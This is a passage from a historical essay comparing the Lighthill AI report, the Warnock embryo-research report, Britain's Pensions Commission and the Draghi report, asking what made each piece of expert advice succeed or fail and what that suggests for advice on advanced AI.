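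Lighthill called machine translation the "most notorious" of the disappointments he described. He cited the ALPAC report as evidence and said that nothing since had shaken its conclusion.

### Replies and a televised debate

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research. He argued that this research had its own aim, finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and had produced most of the concepts and programming languages that the other categories used. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were using heuristics to deal with it. Nobody could yet know how well these would work, so Sutherland called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith". But he admitted that Britain was doing little first-class basic research, and he advised against immediately spending a large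 sum such as £1 million.

The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill, but thought it would be "disastrous" to conclude that AI did not deserve support. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could teach about human thought. He suggested calling the wider subject "cognitive science".

Donald Michie, who had founded Edinburgh's AI research and had the most to lose, complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work without asking for their opinions. He also argued that researchers used robots to test theories, as engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of flight, and that Lighthill had mistaken this test equipment for the subject of the research.

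In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. American researchers had also been writing to Flowers to protest. The critics got a public hearing only after the council had published the survey.

### How independent was Lighthill?

Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on what he might conclude, although it presented his survey as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong and mentions the council's worries about cost. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long principle that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

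This makes the criticism weaker evidence, though it could still be right. Anyone who knew Lighthill's views could have guessed that he would criticize research he had defined by its lack of practical use. By Calvert's reasoning, praise from him would have been far more informative.

According to Michie, a panel of computing specialists had also recommended that the council give machine intelligence special encouragement. The published survey left out Lighthill's specific comments on British research, so outsiders could not check the passages that mattered most for grants.

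Agar found a precedent for Lighthill's three categories in the work of Michie, whose research the Lighthill report damaged most. In a mid-1960s report on computing research at British universities, Michie had drawn automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumb-bell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie, directly or indirectly.

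The overview in the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, though research continued. In 1982 Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill, joined Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In the same period the council backed a new effort on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which became part of the Alvey Programme for computing research. Lighthill remained unrepentant, arguing that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because the university had been able to sideline Michie.

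The survey therefore seems to have deepened and prolonged the council's existing doubts. It probably mattered mainly because it gave the council a distinguished scientist's reasons for disregarding the specialists' advice.

### Why advice to stop is easy to follow

A funder can make a cut just by not renewing a grant, whereas new spending needs a budget, people to do the work and a fresh decision each year. Brooks's letter shows that the academy understood this, since he expected the cuts to spread on their own but thought the case for new money needed a separate argument. Lighthill made no costed recommendations and hardly needed to, because the council had applications waiting and could turn them down one at a time.

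The cuts hurt researchers who depended on the same sponsors and who could protest but had no vote or veto. Neither report therefore shows that experts can get governments to accept advice that powerful groups oppose. Advice to slow down AI development today would meet much more resistance, because private companies pay for most of it and a government cannot stop it by withholding grants.

### Fair criticism and poor forecasts

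Much of the criticism in the two reports was justified. Hutchins agrees that ALPAC was right about the poor quality of machine translation in 1966 and right to call for better aids for translators and more basic research. The committee acknowledged that a sudden breakthrough was possible, though very unlikely. But other scientists took the report to mean that machine translation could not work.

One of the four systems ALPAC had used as examples was a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* recounts how research revived in the 1980s and how later systems learned from large collections of text. Neural networks brought another large improvement in the 2010s, and general-purpose language models now translate scientific text fluently in seconds.

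Lighthill was right that researchers had promised too much. Some told him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and his own forecast for that date was much closer to the truth. He refused to base any decision on what might happen after 2000. But even within the twenty-five years his forecasts covered, he misjudged some tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using it to read cheques. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, largely through the combination of fast search and human-designed formulas that he had described.

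Lighthill's larger mistake was about learning, which he thought feasible in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies. The combinatorial explosion is real, but programs can learn from examples which options are worth trying, so people don't have to write every rule. In 1972, Sutherland had identified learning as an unsolved problem for basic research, the category Lighthill wanted to abandon. General-purpose models now do many of the jobs in category A, including translation and proving theorems.

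Eminent authors and official backing make a report harder to dismiss, whether or not it is right. Lighthill's forecasts would have mattered less if he had been less distinguished. Neither report set a date for checking its conclusions against new evidence, and in Britain, Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer's review came nine years after Lighthill's report. A report on advanced AI could set such a date.

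## The Warnock report on embryo research, 1984

In July 1984 a British committee advised the government to allow research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence. Research funders could act on the ALPAC and Lighthill reports by themselves, but this advice needed an act of Parliament. Seven months after the report, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban such research. But in 1990 Parliament made both of these central recommendations law, and many other countries now have a 14-day limit.

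### The first IVF birth and the committee

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. Scientists had fertilised an egg outside the body and placed the embryo in her mother's womb. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* recounts that the public mood became more critical after the first excitement. IVF also produced embryos that nobody would transfer to a womb, and no British law governed what scientists could do with them.

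In July 1982 the government asked 16 people, led by the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies and safeguards. The group included six doctors, three lawyers, two social workers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren. Warnock noted with approval that ministers had chosen people from many professions and religious traditions.

The committee heard from contributors as different as the British Medical Association and the Chief Rabbi, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). Most of the early letters were hostile. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, by the sociologist Sarah Franklin, draws on committee files that she found in a government store in 2016, including a tally of letters from November 1983,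 when the committee spent a whole day on embryo research. Eight letters supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 opposed experiments on embryos. People who write to committees are seldom typical of the public, but ministers and MPs were getting similar letters.

### Seven dissenters

The members agreed early on to ask how it was right to treat an embryo, and not to try to settle when life begins, which they saw as a matter of belief as much as science. People who disagreed about when life begins could still agree on how to treat an embryo. Most members thought that an embryo deserved special protection, but that research could be justified if it promised real benefits that could not be gained any other way.

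Seven of the 16 members still disagreed with part of the advice on embryo research, and the report included their names and reasons. Three wanted a ban on all experiments because an embryo has the potential to become a person. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from treatment, but thought it wrong to create embryos for research. So 13 members supported some research, and nine supported all the report's recommendations on it.

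Publishing the dissents showed ministers how much support each part of the plan had. The three members who wanted a ban on embryo research also asked for a statutory licensing body to control the handling of embryos in IVF treatment, so all 16 members supported such a body.

### The licensing body and the 14-day limit

The committee called the licensing body by far the most urgent of its 64 recommendations. The body would be independent of government and research institutions, with a lay chair and many lay members. Scientists would need a licence for each project and have to explain why they could not do the work without human embryos. Inspectors would visit laboratories, and unlicensed work on embryos would be a crime.

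No licence could allow research beyond 14 days. As a fertilised egg divides, some of its cells go on to form the placenta and membranes, while others form a small disc from which the embryo proper develops. On the 14th or 15th day a ridge of cells called the primitive streak appears at one end of this disc. Occasionally two streaks form and the embryo becomes identical twins, but twinning cannot happen any later. The committee took the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual, and set the limit just before it appears.

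Witnesses had proposed several other limits:

| Proposed limit | Who proposed it, or why |
|---|---|
| Start of implantation, about day 6 | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| End of implantation, days 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council; Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, because early neural development begins |
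| A few days before day 22 or 23 | Supporters of a purely utilitarian test, to be sure the embryo could not feel pain |

The committee admitted that development is continuous and that biology did not provide a single point at which research must stop. But it thought "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". In the foreword, it argued that nearly everyone wanted some limits, though people disagreed about where they should be. A society without limits in matters of birth and death, it said, would have no moral scruples, "and this nobody wants". The law therefore needed a definite limit, even though many people would have put it somewhere else.

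A limit in days is also practical. An inspector can check it against laboratory records, and an MP can debate it without knowing much embryology. A rule that allowed research until an embryo might feel pain would have led to arguments about individual projects.

An advisory board to the US government had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, as *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* points out. Warnock's committee combined this limit with a licensing system and criminal penalties.

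### Enoch Powell's bill

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates on the report, in October and November 1984, opposed embryo research (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011, *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*). In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body except to help a named woman have a child.

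Powell told MPs he had felt a deep and instinctive revulsion when he read the report. He also objected to Parliament letting a panel, however expert, decide case by case which experiments to allow. Campaigners had collected two million signatures for a ban in less than two months, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), the official record of the debate. Their petition quoted with approval the committee's statement that the embryo's status was a matter of fundamental principle and belonged in legislation.

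After the vote of 238 to 66 for Powell's bill on 15 February 1985, The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that Powell had probably destroyed the chance of a law based on the report. The government was split. Norman Fowler, the minister who had received the report, voted against the bill, but three other ministers in his department and three other members of the Cabinet voted for it. Most of the Cabinet abstained, according to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985).

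However, MPs had approved only the principle of the bill, which still had several stages to go. Bills from individual MPs get little debating time, and the government would not provide more. On 7 June a supporter, Andrew Bowden, moved that the House should sit for as long as the bill needed. But MPs had spent most of the day debating when to hold a by-election. Hansard (1985) shows that Bowden began at 2.15 pm, 15 minutes before business ended, and the bill ran out of time. When Ken Hargreaves tried to revive the ban the next year, Hansard records him complaining that a minority's tactics had thwarted the will of Parliament.

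The supporters of embryo research had lost the vote badly and were saved by parliamentary procedure. With a few more hours of debate, the Commons might well have passed a ban in 1985, and the Warnock report would now be an example of expert advice that Parliament rejected.

### Voluntary licensing and the scientists' campaign

Scientists had started preparing a temporary substitute for the law even before the vote. M. C. Macnaughton, president of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, had sat on Warnock's committee. Alarmed by the debate in the Lords, he suggested a joint scheme with the Medical Research Council, the main public funder of medical science. Fowler was worried about pressure for a moratorium and, according to an internal council memo, was thinking of asking the same two bodies to regulate themselves.

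The result was the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which began work in 1985. It inspected IVF clinics, reviewed research projects and adopted the 14-day limit. It had no legal powers, but it let the profession show that licensing was workable and gave ministers an answer to critics who said nobody was in control.

Meanwhile three Cambridge researchers, Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had begun writing to MPs and newspapers. A ban would have stopped much of their research. McLaren and Macnaughton joined the lobbying, and in November 1985 the campaign became an organisation called Progress.

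The campaigners increasingly talked about genetic disease. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when people were asked to suppose it would help eliminate such diseases. By January 1988, a briefing that Progress sent to every MP had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on preventing disability.

Their best example was preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors test an IVF embryo for an inherited disease before transferring it to the womb. Powell approved of such tests and insisted that his bill would allow them. He lost some allies over this, who objected that doctors would discard the embryos that failed. His approval also gave the scientists an argument, because developing the tests would require experiments that he wanted to ban.

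McLaren drafted the passage in the Warnock report that described such testing as unlikely to be feasible for a considerable time. Less than a year later, in March 1985, she wrote in *Nature* that it was almost within reach. Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, a team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancies after such a test, and Winston believed that this changed MPs' minds. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political threat had also given scientists a reason to develop a technique they had neglected for years. Johnson was one of the Cambridge campaigners and is therefore not a neutral historian, but the study also draws on Powell's private papers.

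### The free vote and the 1990 Act

The government avoided taking a side on embryo research. In 1987 it promised a bill with two alternative clauses, one banning the research and one allowing it on embryos up to 14 days old. It also promised a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

Opponents of research had 45 fewer votes than in 1985, and supporters had 298 more. The two votes were on different bills and a general election came between them, but the comparison suggests that Powell's majority was less solid than it looked. His 238 votes came from little more than a third of the House, and most MPs had not voted.

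The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license treatment and research. *The embryo as moral work object* says the promise of this regulator was crucial to passing the Act, because it made scientists answerable to the public.

### How the report survived

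The Warnock report's plan took six years to succeed, with little more than the sympathy of a few ministers, whereas the Acheson–Lilienthal plan failed within a year despite having a president's support.

Delay helped the supporters of embryo research, which was probably the most important difference from the atomic plan. Research was legal until Parliament acted, so they only had to block a ban while they tried to change people's minds. Supporters of the atomic plan had no such advantage, because the Soviet Union was building a bomb during the negotiations.

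Two members of the committee, McLaren and Macnaughton, also spent years defending its recommendations, and Macnaughton helped start the body that put much of the report into practice. The consultants of 1946, by contrast, refused any further role when Baruch took over their plan.

Ministers could not easily ignore the subject, because clinics kept treating patients and opponents kept proposing bans. Supporters and opponents of embryo research both wanted a law. When the government finally had to write one, the Warnock committee had already designed a system of regulation, and a free vote on two clauses let a divided Cabinet go ahead without first agreeing on embryo research.

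### Was the limit arbitrary?

Critics have often called the 14-day limit arbitrary. The committee's staff had already raised this concern in a paper for the November 1983 meeting, which described the possible cut-off points as "somewhat arbitrary" because a new technique could remove the reason for any of them. Day 14 has no special importance for someone who believes that an embryo has a full right to life from fertilisation, and someone who cares only about pain could accept a later limit.

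*Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* defends the 14-day limit on the grounds that the primitive streak appears at about that time and that twinning is no longer possible afterwards. This shows that something happens around day 14, but not that it matters morally. It is not obvious why an embryo that might still become two people should have less protection than one that can become only one.

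The committee's own argument is stronger because it does not depend on the primitive streak having any special moral importance. If people will never agree on the right limit but nearly all want one, any choice will be somewhat arbitrary, as voting ages are, and a clear limit that most people can tolerate is better than none. Franklin thinks British law has lasted partly because it does not rest on an absolute principle. The law allows scientists to do controversial research, and in return they accept strict supervision backed by criminal law.

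Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, has a different objection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she points out that in the 1980s nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days. The limit therefore barely restricted scientists' work, and she wonders whether it was ever a moral constraint. Her point helps explain why the profession accepted the limit so readily. Some proposed capability thresholds for AI would also be limits that nobody can yet reach, and such limits are easier to agree on than to keep once they come within reach.

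### Proposals for a longer limit

In 2016 two research groups reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days, and debate about the 14-day limit revived. Two years later *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* discussed doubling it. The HFEA has since called for a reassessment of the limit.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, went slightly further and recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Scientists who wanted to grow embryos beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The council expects the extra time to help researchers understand miscarriage and developmental conditions, because they could watch the neural tube close and the first organs form.

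The council based its advice partly on a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. The biologists Norah Fogarty and Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed the proposal. Smajdor replied that the public had learned about the likely benefits from scientists, who stand to gain the most from a longer limit. Smajdor also argued that similar promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

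Thirty days is later than any limit the medical bodies proposed to Warnock's committee. The three members who opposed all experiments warned in 1984 that any time limit would be loosened over time. The legal limit has not changed since 1990, but for most of that period no laboratory could grow an embryo for that long. Only Parliament can change the limit. The Nuffield Council's plan would keep both the licensing body and a fixed maximum in law.

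## The Pensions Commission in Britain, 2002–2006

Twenty years after Warnock's committee proposed a limit on research that no scientist could yet do, the Pensions Commission asked almost everyone in Britain to give something up. The commission advised the government to raise the state pension age, make employers pay into their workers' pensions, and spend more on the state pension. The chancellor, Gordon Brown, opposed important parts of this plan, yet Parliament enacted most of it within three years.

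### A commission that two rivals could accept

In 2002 the immediate worry was that companies were closing final-salary schemes, which promise a pension based on an employee's earnings. Officials around the prime minister, Tony Blair, were also starting to worry about what future pensioners would live on. Since Margaret Thatcher's first term, governments had raised the state pension in line with prices rather than earnings, so it was falling further behind wages. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, had responded with means-tested top-ups, which lifted nearly two million pensioners out of poverty, according to Prospect's *Turner gets it right on pensions*. But the top-ups shrank as a pensioner's other income grew, so people with small savings gained less from having saved.

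Blair and Brown could not agree on what to do about pensions. Brown accepted a commission only on condition that its final report came after the 2005 election (Paxton and Rutter, *Reviewing reviews*, 2025). He may have hoped to bury the findings by then. The Treasury also insisted that the remit cover private pensions and leave out the state pension.

The fullest account of what followed is *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010), the record of a seminar that the Institute for Government, a London think tank, held with commissioners, officials and a former minister. Most of them had helped bring about the reform, so the record is more reliable on how they worked than on whether they were right.

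Whitehall argued about how many commissioners to appoint. The first proposal was for one, while the Treasury wanted many. The final number was three, which participants attributed mostly to luck. Blair, Brown and the work and pensions secretary nominated the members between them. Adair Turner, the chair, had run the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' organisation, and worked for the consultancy McKinsey. Jeannie Drake was a trade union leader, and John Hills of the London School of Economics was an expert on tax and welfare.

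Both rivals had helped to choose the commission, so neither could easily dismiss it as the other's project. Its members' backgrounds also made their advice more persuasive. By Calvert's reasoning, support for later retirement is more informative when it comes from a trade unionist than from an employer, and support for compulsory employer contributions is more informative when it comes from a former employers' leader than from a trade unionist.

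For an earlier review of health spending, Brown had preferred the banker Derek Wanless to Turner, who wanted to ask more fundamental questions. On pensions, Turner again went beyond what the Treasury wanted. The commission secured wording that let it examine how the state pension affected private saving. Because means-testing weakened the reason to save, the commission could examine the state pension after all. Participants later said that working around the remit had been exhausting.

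### Diagnosis before prescription

The commission had only six analysts, mostly from the Department for Work and Pensions, and kept them separate from the department's own policy work. Neither Turner nor Hills had specialised in pensions. The commission went back to the original data and built its own models. The team assembled 420 slides on pension provision among ethnic minorities, a neglected question.

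By the summer of 2004 the commissioners broadly agreed on what to recommend, but the report they published that October contained only their diagnosis and the possible responses. Employers, unions and ministers then had a year to challenge the figures before they knew which policies the commissioners would base on them.

The report set out four choices: pensioners could become poorer relative to everyone else, or people could pay more tax, save more, or retire later. "There are no alternatives to these four choices," it said, as quoted in Management-Issues' *Work more save more or die poor*. If taxes, savings and retirement ages stayed the same, pensioners' average income would fall by about 30% relative to the national average by 2035. Maintaining existing levels of provision would cost an extra £57 billion a year, according to Eurofound's *Pensions crisis under debate*.

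Arithmetic shows why there was no fifth option. Government actuaries projected that for every 100 people aged 20 to 64, the number aged 65 or over would rise from 27 to 48 by 2050. If workers kept passing on the same share of their income to pensioners, 48 pensioners would share what 27 had shared before, and each would get 44% less relative to a worker. To prevent this, the share workers gave up in taxes or savings would have to rise by 78%, or people would have to work for longer, which would add workers and reduce the number of pensioners. This calculation leaves out a good deal, such as income from investments abroad, but anyone who rejected one option could see that they would need more of another.

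The commission also explained why so many people saved too little. By 2004, 54% of private-sector workers were relying on the state pension alone. Only about 0.5% of people decided how much to save by calculating what they would need. The rest saved if the state enrolled them, if a pension came with their job, or if somebody sold them one.

Selling pensions to people in small firms was expensive. It required annual charges of 1.5–2% of the fund, compared with 0.1% in the scheme run by Unilever, a very large employer. Over 20 years, a 1.5% charge takes 26% of what an investment would otherwise be worth, a 2% charge takes 33%, and Unilever's 0.1% charge takes 2%. A large, cheap scheme that people joined automatically might solve this problem, but advertising campaigns could not.

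In *Pensions*, the economist Barr (2005) called the commission's diagnosis correct and based his own proposals on it. The Pensions Policy Institute (2005), an independent research body, was more critical. It thought that some assumptions were too simple and that the commission had missed chances to do new analysis. But it too discussed answers to the question the commission had posed, beginning with later retirement.

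A reader commenting on an Institute for Government article (2010) argued that the commission had mainly established the obvious and that six months would have been enough, because the obstacle in Britain was a lack of political will. The commissioners' timetable partly supports this, since they had settled the outline of their plan well over a year before they published it. But they spent the remaining time persuading other people to accept the problem, which six months of analysis would not have done.

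### A package with costs for everyone

The second report, published on 30 November 2005, recommended automatic enrolment, in which employers sign their workers up for a pension and workers can opt out. Workers would contribute 4% of their earnings, employers 3%, and the government 1% through tax relief or a credit. Turner expected this to add 0.6% to private-sector labour costs, according to Management-Issues' *Commission sets out solutions to pensions crisis*.

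The state pension would again rise with earnings from 2010 and would depend less on means tests. In return, the pension age for both sexes would rise to 66 by 2030, 67 by 2040 and 68 by 2050 (BBC News, *At-a-glance*, 2005).

Workers would get an employer's contribution and a better state pension, but they would have to save more and work longer. Employers would have to contribute, though small firms would get access to a cheap scheme for the first time. The Treasury would pay for linking the state pension to earnings but save money by raising the pension age.

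The parts also depended on one another. A better state pension with fewer means tests made private saving more worthwhile, and a later pension age kept down the cost of that pension. Anyone who wanted to remove one of the burdens, such as the later pension age, had to say how else they would fund the benefits it supported. This worked because there were few enough recommendations to negotiate as a single bargain, which would be impossible with the hundreds of proposals in the Draghi report, which covers much of the European economy.

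Delay made the later pension age easier to accept. Under the eventual law, the age would not begin to rise above 65 until April 2024, so the change affected nobody who was over 48 when Parliament passed it, including the voters closest to retirement, who would have had the most reason to be angry.

Raising the pension age slowly did not answer every objection. The TUC, the trade union federation, at first refused to accept a higher pension age, citing the commission's own finding that 65-year-old men in the highest socio-economic groups could expect to live four years longer than those in the lowest. An extra year's wait therefore takes a larger share of a poorer man's retirement, however gradually the age rises. The Pensions Policy Institute (2006) complained that better-off pensioners would gain first, since improvements for poorer people would take decades to build up. It also warned that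 later governments could easily change such a complicated transition.

### The public, the lobbies and the Treasury

About 300 people at a time attended "Pension Days" around the country, where they heard the analysis and worked through the options. Polling beforehand found that 80% doubted the need for a higher pension age, but according to the Institute for Government, they had changed their minds by the end of the day. This is weak evidence of what the millions who did not attend thought, and the Institute gives no figures for how many participants still accepted a higher pension age a month later.

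Press coverage is some evidence that the wider public grew used to the idea of working longer, or at least stopped being shocked by it. James Purnell, a former pensions minister, recalled that stories about it had moved from the front pages to page three and then deep inside the newspapers.

The commissioners also went through the evidence with 90 people from the pensions industry and charities at one large meeting. Drake could speak to the unions and Turner to employers, each as a former insider. The TUC and the CBI both eventually backed the package, but in February 2006 the CBI was still asking for employers to have the right to opt out, and for incentives for small firms that would cost about £500 million a year.

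The Treasury was the hardest opponent. Brown thought linking the state pension to earnings was unaffordable. Leaks before publication led to speculation that Labour might ignore the findings entirely, according to Brightmine's *Turner report recommends raising state pension age*. The day after the report came out, the commission had to clarify how it had calculated the costs.

Ministers saw the text only after it had gone to the printers, so they could not negotiate to weaken it. The Treasury's obvious displeasure helped convince outsiders that the commission was independent. Paxton and Rutter advise reviewers to avoid surprising anyone who has to act on a report. The commission could withhold the text from ministers without greatly surprising them, because anyone who had accepted the 2004 diagnosis could guess the direction of the 2005 plan, and a team in the pensions department had been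 preparing for it while the commission worked.

An independent report could not settle the argument inside the government. Blair spent five or six hours a week on pensions at critical points, and the work and pensions secretary, John Hutton, refused to compromise with the Treasury. The commission continued its work until April 2006 to answer its critics. It conceded some details but kept about 90% of its proposals. The government published its plans that May.

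### Cross-party consent and two Acts

The commissioners had also talked to the opposition parties, including David Willetts for the Conservatives and David Laws and Steve Webb for the Liberal Democrats. Some participants later thought they should have done more of this, because they kept having to persuade the parties again.

The Pensions Act 2007 restored the link to earnings, reduced the years of contributions needed for a full basic pension to 30, and raised the pension age in stages to 68. The Pensions Act 2008 required employers to enrol their workers in a pension, and it set up a low-cost scheme, the National Employment Savings Trust (Nest). Rutter, Davies and Tetlow's *Lessons for the government's 'revived' Pensions Commission* notes that the 2008 Act passed with cross-party support. The Conservatives feared that Nest might lead employers with better schemes to cut their contributions.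 But after they took office in coalition with the Liberal Democrats in 2010, a quick review recommended going ahead.

In *Statecraft and incremental change*, Massala and Pearce (2022) draw on thirty interviews with people involved and conclude that the parties kept the reform out of electoral competition. Building on the existing pension system helped, but they add that it had the drawback of ruling out more radical alternatives.

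| | Commission, 2005 | Government plan, 2006 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pension age | 66 by 2030, 67 by 2040, 68 by 2050 | Rising to 68 from 2044 | Reached 66 in 2020; 67 due by April 2028, 68 by April 2046 |
| Yearly increase in the state pension | In line with earnings from 2010 | In line with earnings, probably from 2012 | Highest of earnings, prices or 2.5% |
| Workplace saving | Automatic enrolment in a national scheme if the employer has none | Automatic enrolment from 2012 | In force for all employers, with Nest alongside private providers |
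| Default contribution | 8% | 8% | 8%, since April 2019 |
| Permanent advisory commission | Recommended | Rejected | None |

The pension age reached 66 ten years earlier than the commission had proposed, and it is due to reach 67 twelve years earlier. The long delay before the increase made it easier to pass but did not bind later governments. The transition was easy to change, as the Pensions Policy Institute had said it would be, and people who had planned around the original dates had to wait longer than they expected. Governments also changed the state pension, making it more generous than the commission had proposed.

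The agreement between the parties also had limits. In 2014 the Conservative chancellor George Osborne suddenly scrapped the rules that had in effect made people turn their savings into a guaranteed income for life. The commission had never proposed this change. In *Framing the future*, Shorthouse, Harrop and Robinson (2020) judge that it broke the consensus.

### More savers, but not enough saving

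Automatic enrolment began in 2012. The share of British workers in a private pension scheme rose from 47% that year to 76% in 2018, according to official statistics that Massala and Pearce cite in *How to develop and implement reform that lasts*. About nine in ten eligible employees now save into a workplace pension, and some 11 million more people are saving than in 2012. Only 8–10% of those enrolled opt out.

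The evidence that the commission caused these changes is much stronger than the evidence that Britain's healthcare AI commission caused the acceptance of 44 recommendations. Pension participation had been falling before employers' new duties began. Officials in the pensions department had assumed that a higher pension age and a link to earnings were both ruled out, and the Treasury had tried to keep the state pension out of the commission's remit. The government went on to do several things that it had not planned and that the Treasury, its most powerful department, opposed.

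The main criticism is that the contributions are too low. The 8% applies only to earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, so for someone on £20,000 the minimum comes to about £1,100 a year, or 5.5% of pay. The first commission meant this as a base that people would add to voluntarily, but many never did. The inertia that keeps people in a pension scheme also keeps them at its default rate. The Second Pensions Commission's *Pensions 2050* (2026) found that a third of eligible private-sector employees, and half of the lowest-paid, get only the legal minimum.

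About two-fifths (43%) of working-age people, or 15 million, are saving too little to meet the first commission's targets. For a typical full-time employee, the target was a retirement income of about two-thirds of previous earnings. The new commission thinks these targets may be too ambitious for some groups. Thirteen percent of working-age people are on course to fall short of a basic minimum standard of living.

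Higher contributions would also lock up money that families may need for emergencies such as a broken boiler. Two in five working-age families have less than £1,000 in savings, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Future proofing*. At the 2010 seminar, some of those who took part in the first commission said they had compromised too much with the pensions industry, which left many people with several small pension pots that they could not easily combine.

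### The revived commission

In July 2025 the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, launched a second Pensions Commission modelled on the first. Drake returned, joined by the businessman Ian Cheshire, who also chairs the Institute for Government's governors, and the academic Nick Pearce, who co-wrote the studies of the earlier reform. The new commission also began with a diagnosis. Its interim report, *Pensions 2050*, published in May 2026, makes no firm recommendations but found that almost half of working-age people are not paying into a pension in a typical month. Only 4% of people who are wholly self-employed are saving for retirement, according to the UK government's *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission*. The final report is due in early 2027.

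Ministers have again put off the costs by ruling out any change in contribution rates before the next election. They have also left the state pension age to a separate review led by Suzy Morrissey, as the UK government's *Finishing the job* sets out. This makes it harder for the commissioners to offer a better pension in exchange for a later one, which was the central bargain of 2005. Turner's commission got around a similar restriction, and Rutter and colleagues urge the new one to consider the issues just as broadly.

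In an interview for the University of Bath's *Pension Reforms in the UK* (2020), five years before he joined the new commission, Pearce said that a new body could probably copy the first one's size, composition and broad remit, but he did not think it could count on politicians playing the same part. The new commission has so far made no recommendations.

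## The Draghi report on European competitiveness, 2024

Unlike the Pensions Commission's short package, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy contains hundreds of recommendations, and the most ambitious need the consent of all 27 European Union member states. Within days the report became the main reference for EU economic policy, and some people now want a similar one on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match humans at most cognitive work. Two years later the EU had carried out between 16% and 30% of Draghi's recommendations, depending on the count, but none of the reforms that would take the most power from national governments.

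### One author with a famous name

Draghi was president of the European Central Bank (ECB) from 2011 to 2019 and prime minister of Italy in 2021 and 2022. In 2012, when investors were betting that the euro would break up, he promised that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve it, and the panic subsided. Few other people had both run a major EU institution and sat among the national leaders who would have to act on the report's advice.

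Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Mario Draghi for the report in September 2023. The Commission is the EU's executive and the only body that can propose EU laws, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to pass them. The Commission could therefore act on some of Draghi's advice by itself, but could only start the process on the rest.

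Draghi worked with a small team inside the Commission, and he alone signed the report. His team received 236 contributions, in writing or in meetings, from companies, universities, think tanks, EU bodies and others. He presented the report on 9 September 2024, while von der Leyen was choosing her commissioners for a second five-year term.

### The diagnosis and the bill

The first part of the report is short and sets out a strategy. The second, more than 300 pages long, covers ten sectors and five broader policy areas. Draghi argued that the EU economy had grown too slowly compared with America's and that without faster growth Europe could not pay for its defence, its climate plans or its ageing population. *The Agenda-Setting Nature of Draghi’s Report for the New European Commission* (De Vries, 2024) quotes his warning that if the EU could no longer provide prosperity, freedom and security,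 it would have "lost its reason for being".

Draghi wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China in innovation, cut carbon emissions in a way that helped industry, and depend less on other countries for its security and raw materials. On innovation, he described a "middle tech trap" in which large European companies keep investing in established industries and very few start-ups grow into global firms. High energy prices make this worse. A year after the report, Draghi (2025) said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that natural gas still cost nearly four times as much in the EU as in the United States, and industrial electricity more than twice as much.

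Three of Draghi's recommendations were especially demanding. He estimated that Europe needed to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year, about 4.5% of its GDP. He wanted the EU to fund part of the public share through joint borrowing. He also wanted governments to take more decisions by majority vote, so that a single country could block fewer of them.

The EU had borrowed jointly on a large scale after the pandemic, but only as a temporary measure. Northern and southern governments had argued about joint borrowing since the financial crisis of 2008. Draghi proposed stronger rules to control national debts in return for common debt. Abolishing vetoes is even harder, because every government would have to agree to give up its own.

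De Vries points out that Draghi had long supported joint borrowing. By Calvert's argument about biased advisers, a German or Dutch minister who opposed common debt therefore learned little from hearing that Draghi still favoured it. The same advice from a former head of the German central bank would have been much harder to dismiss.

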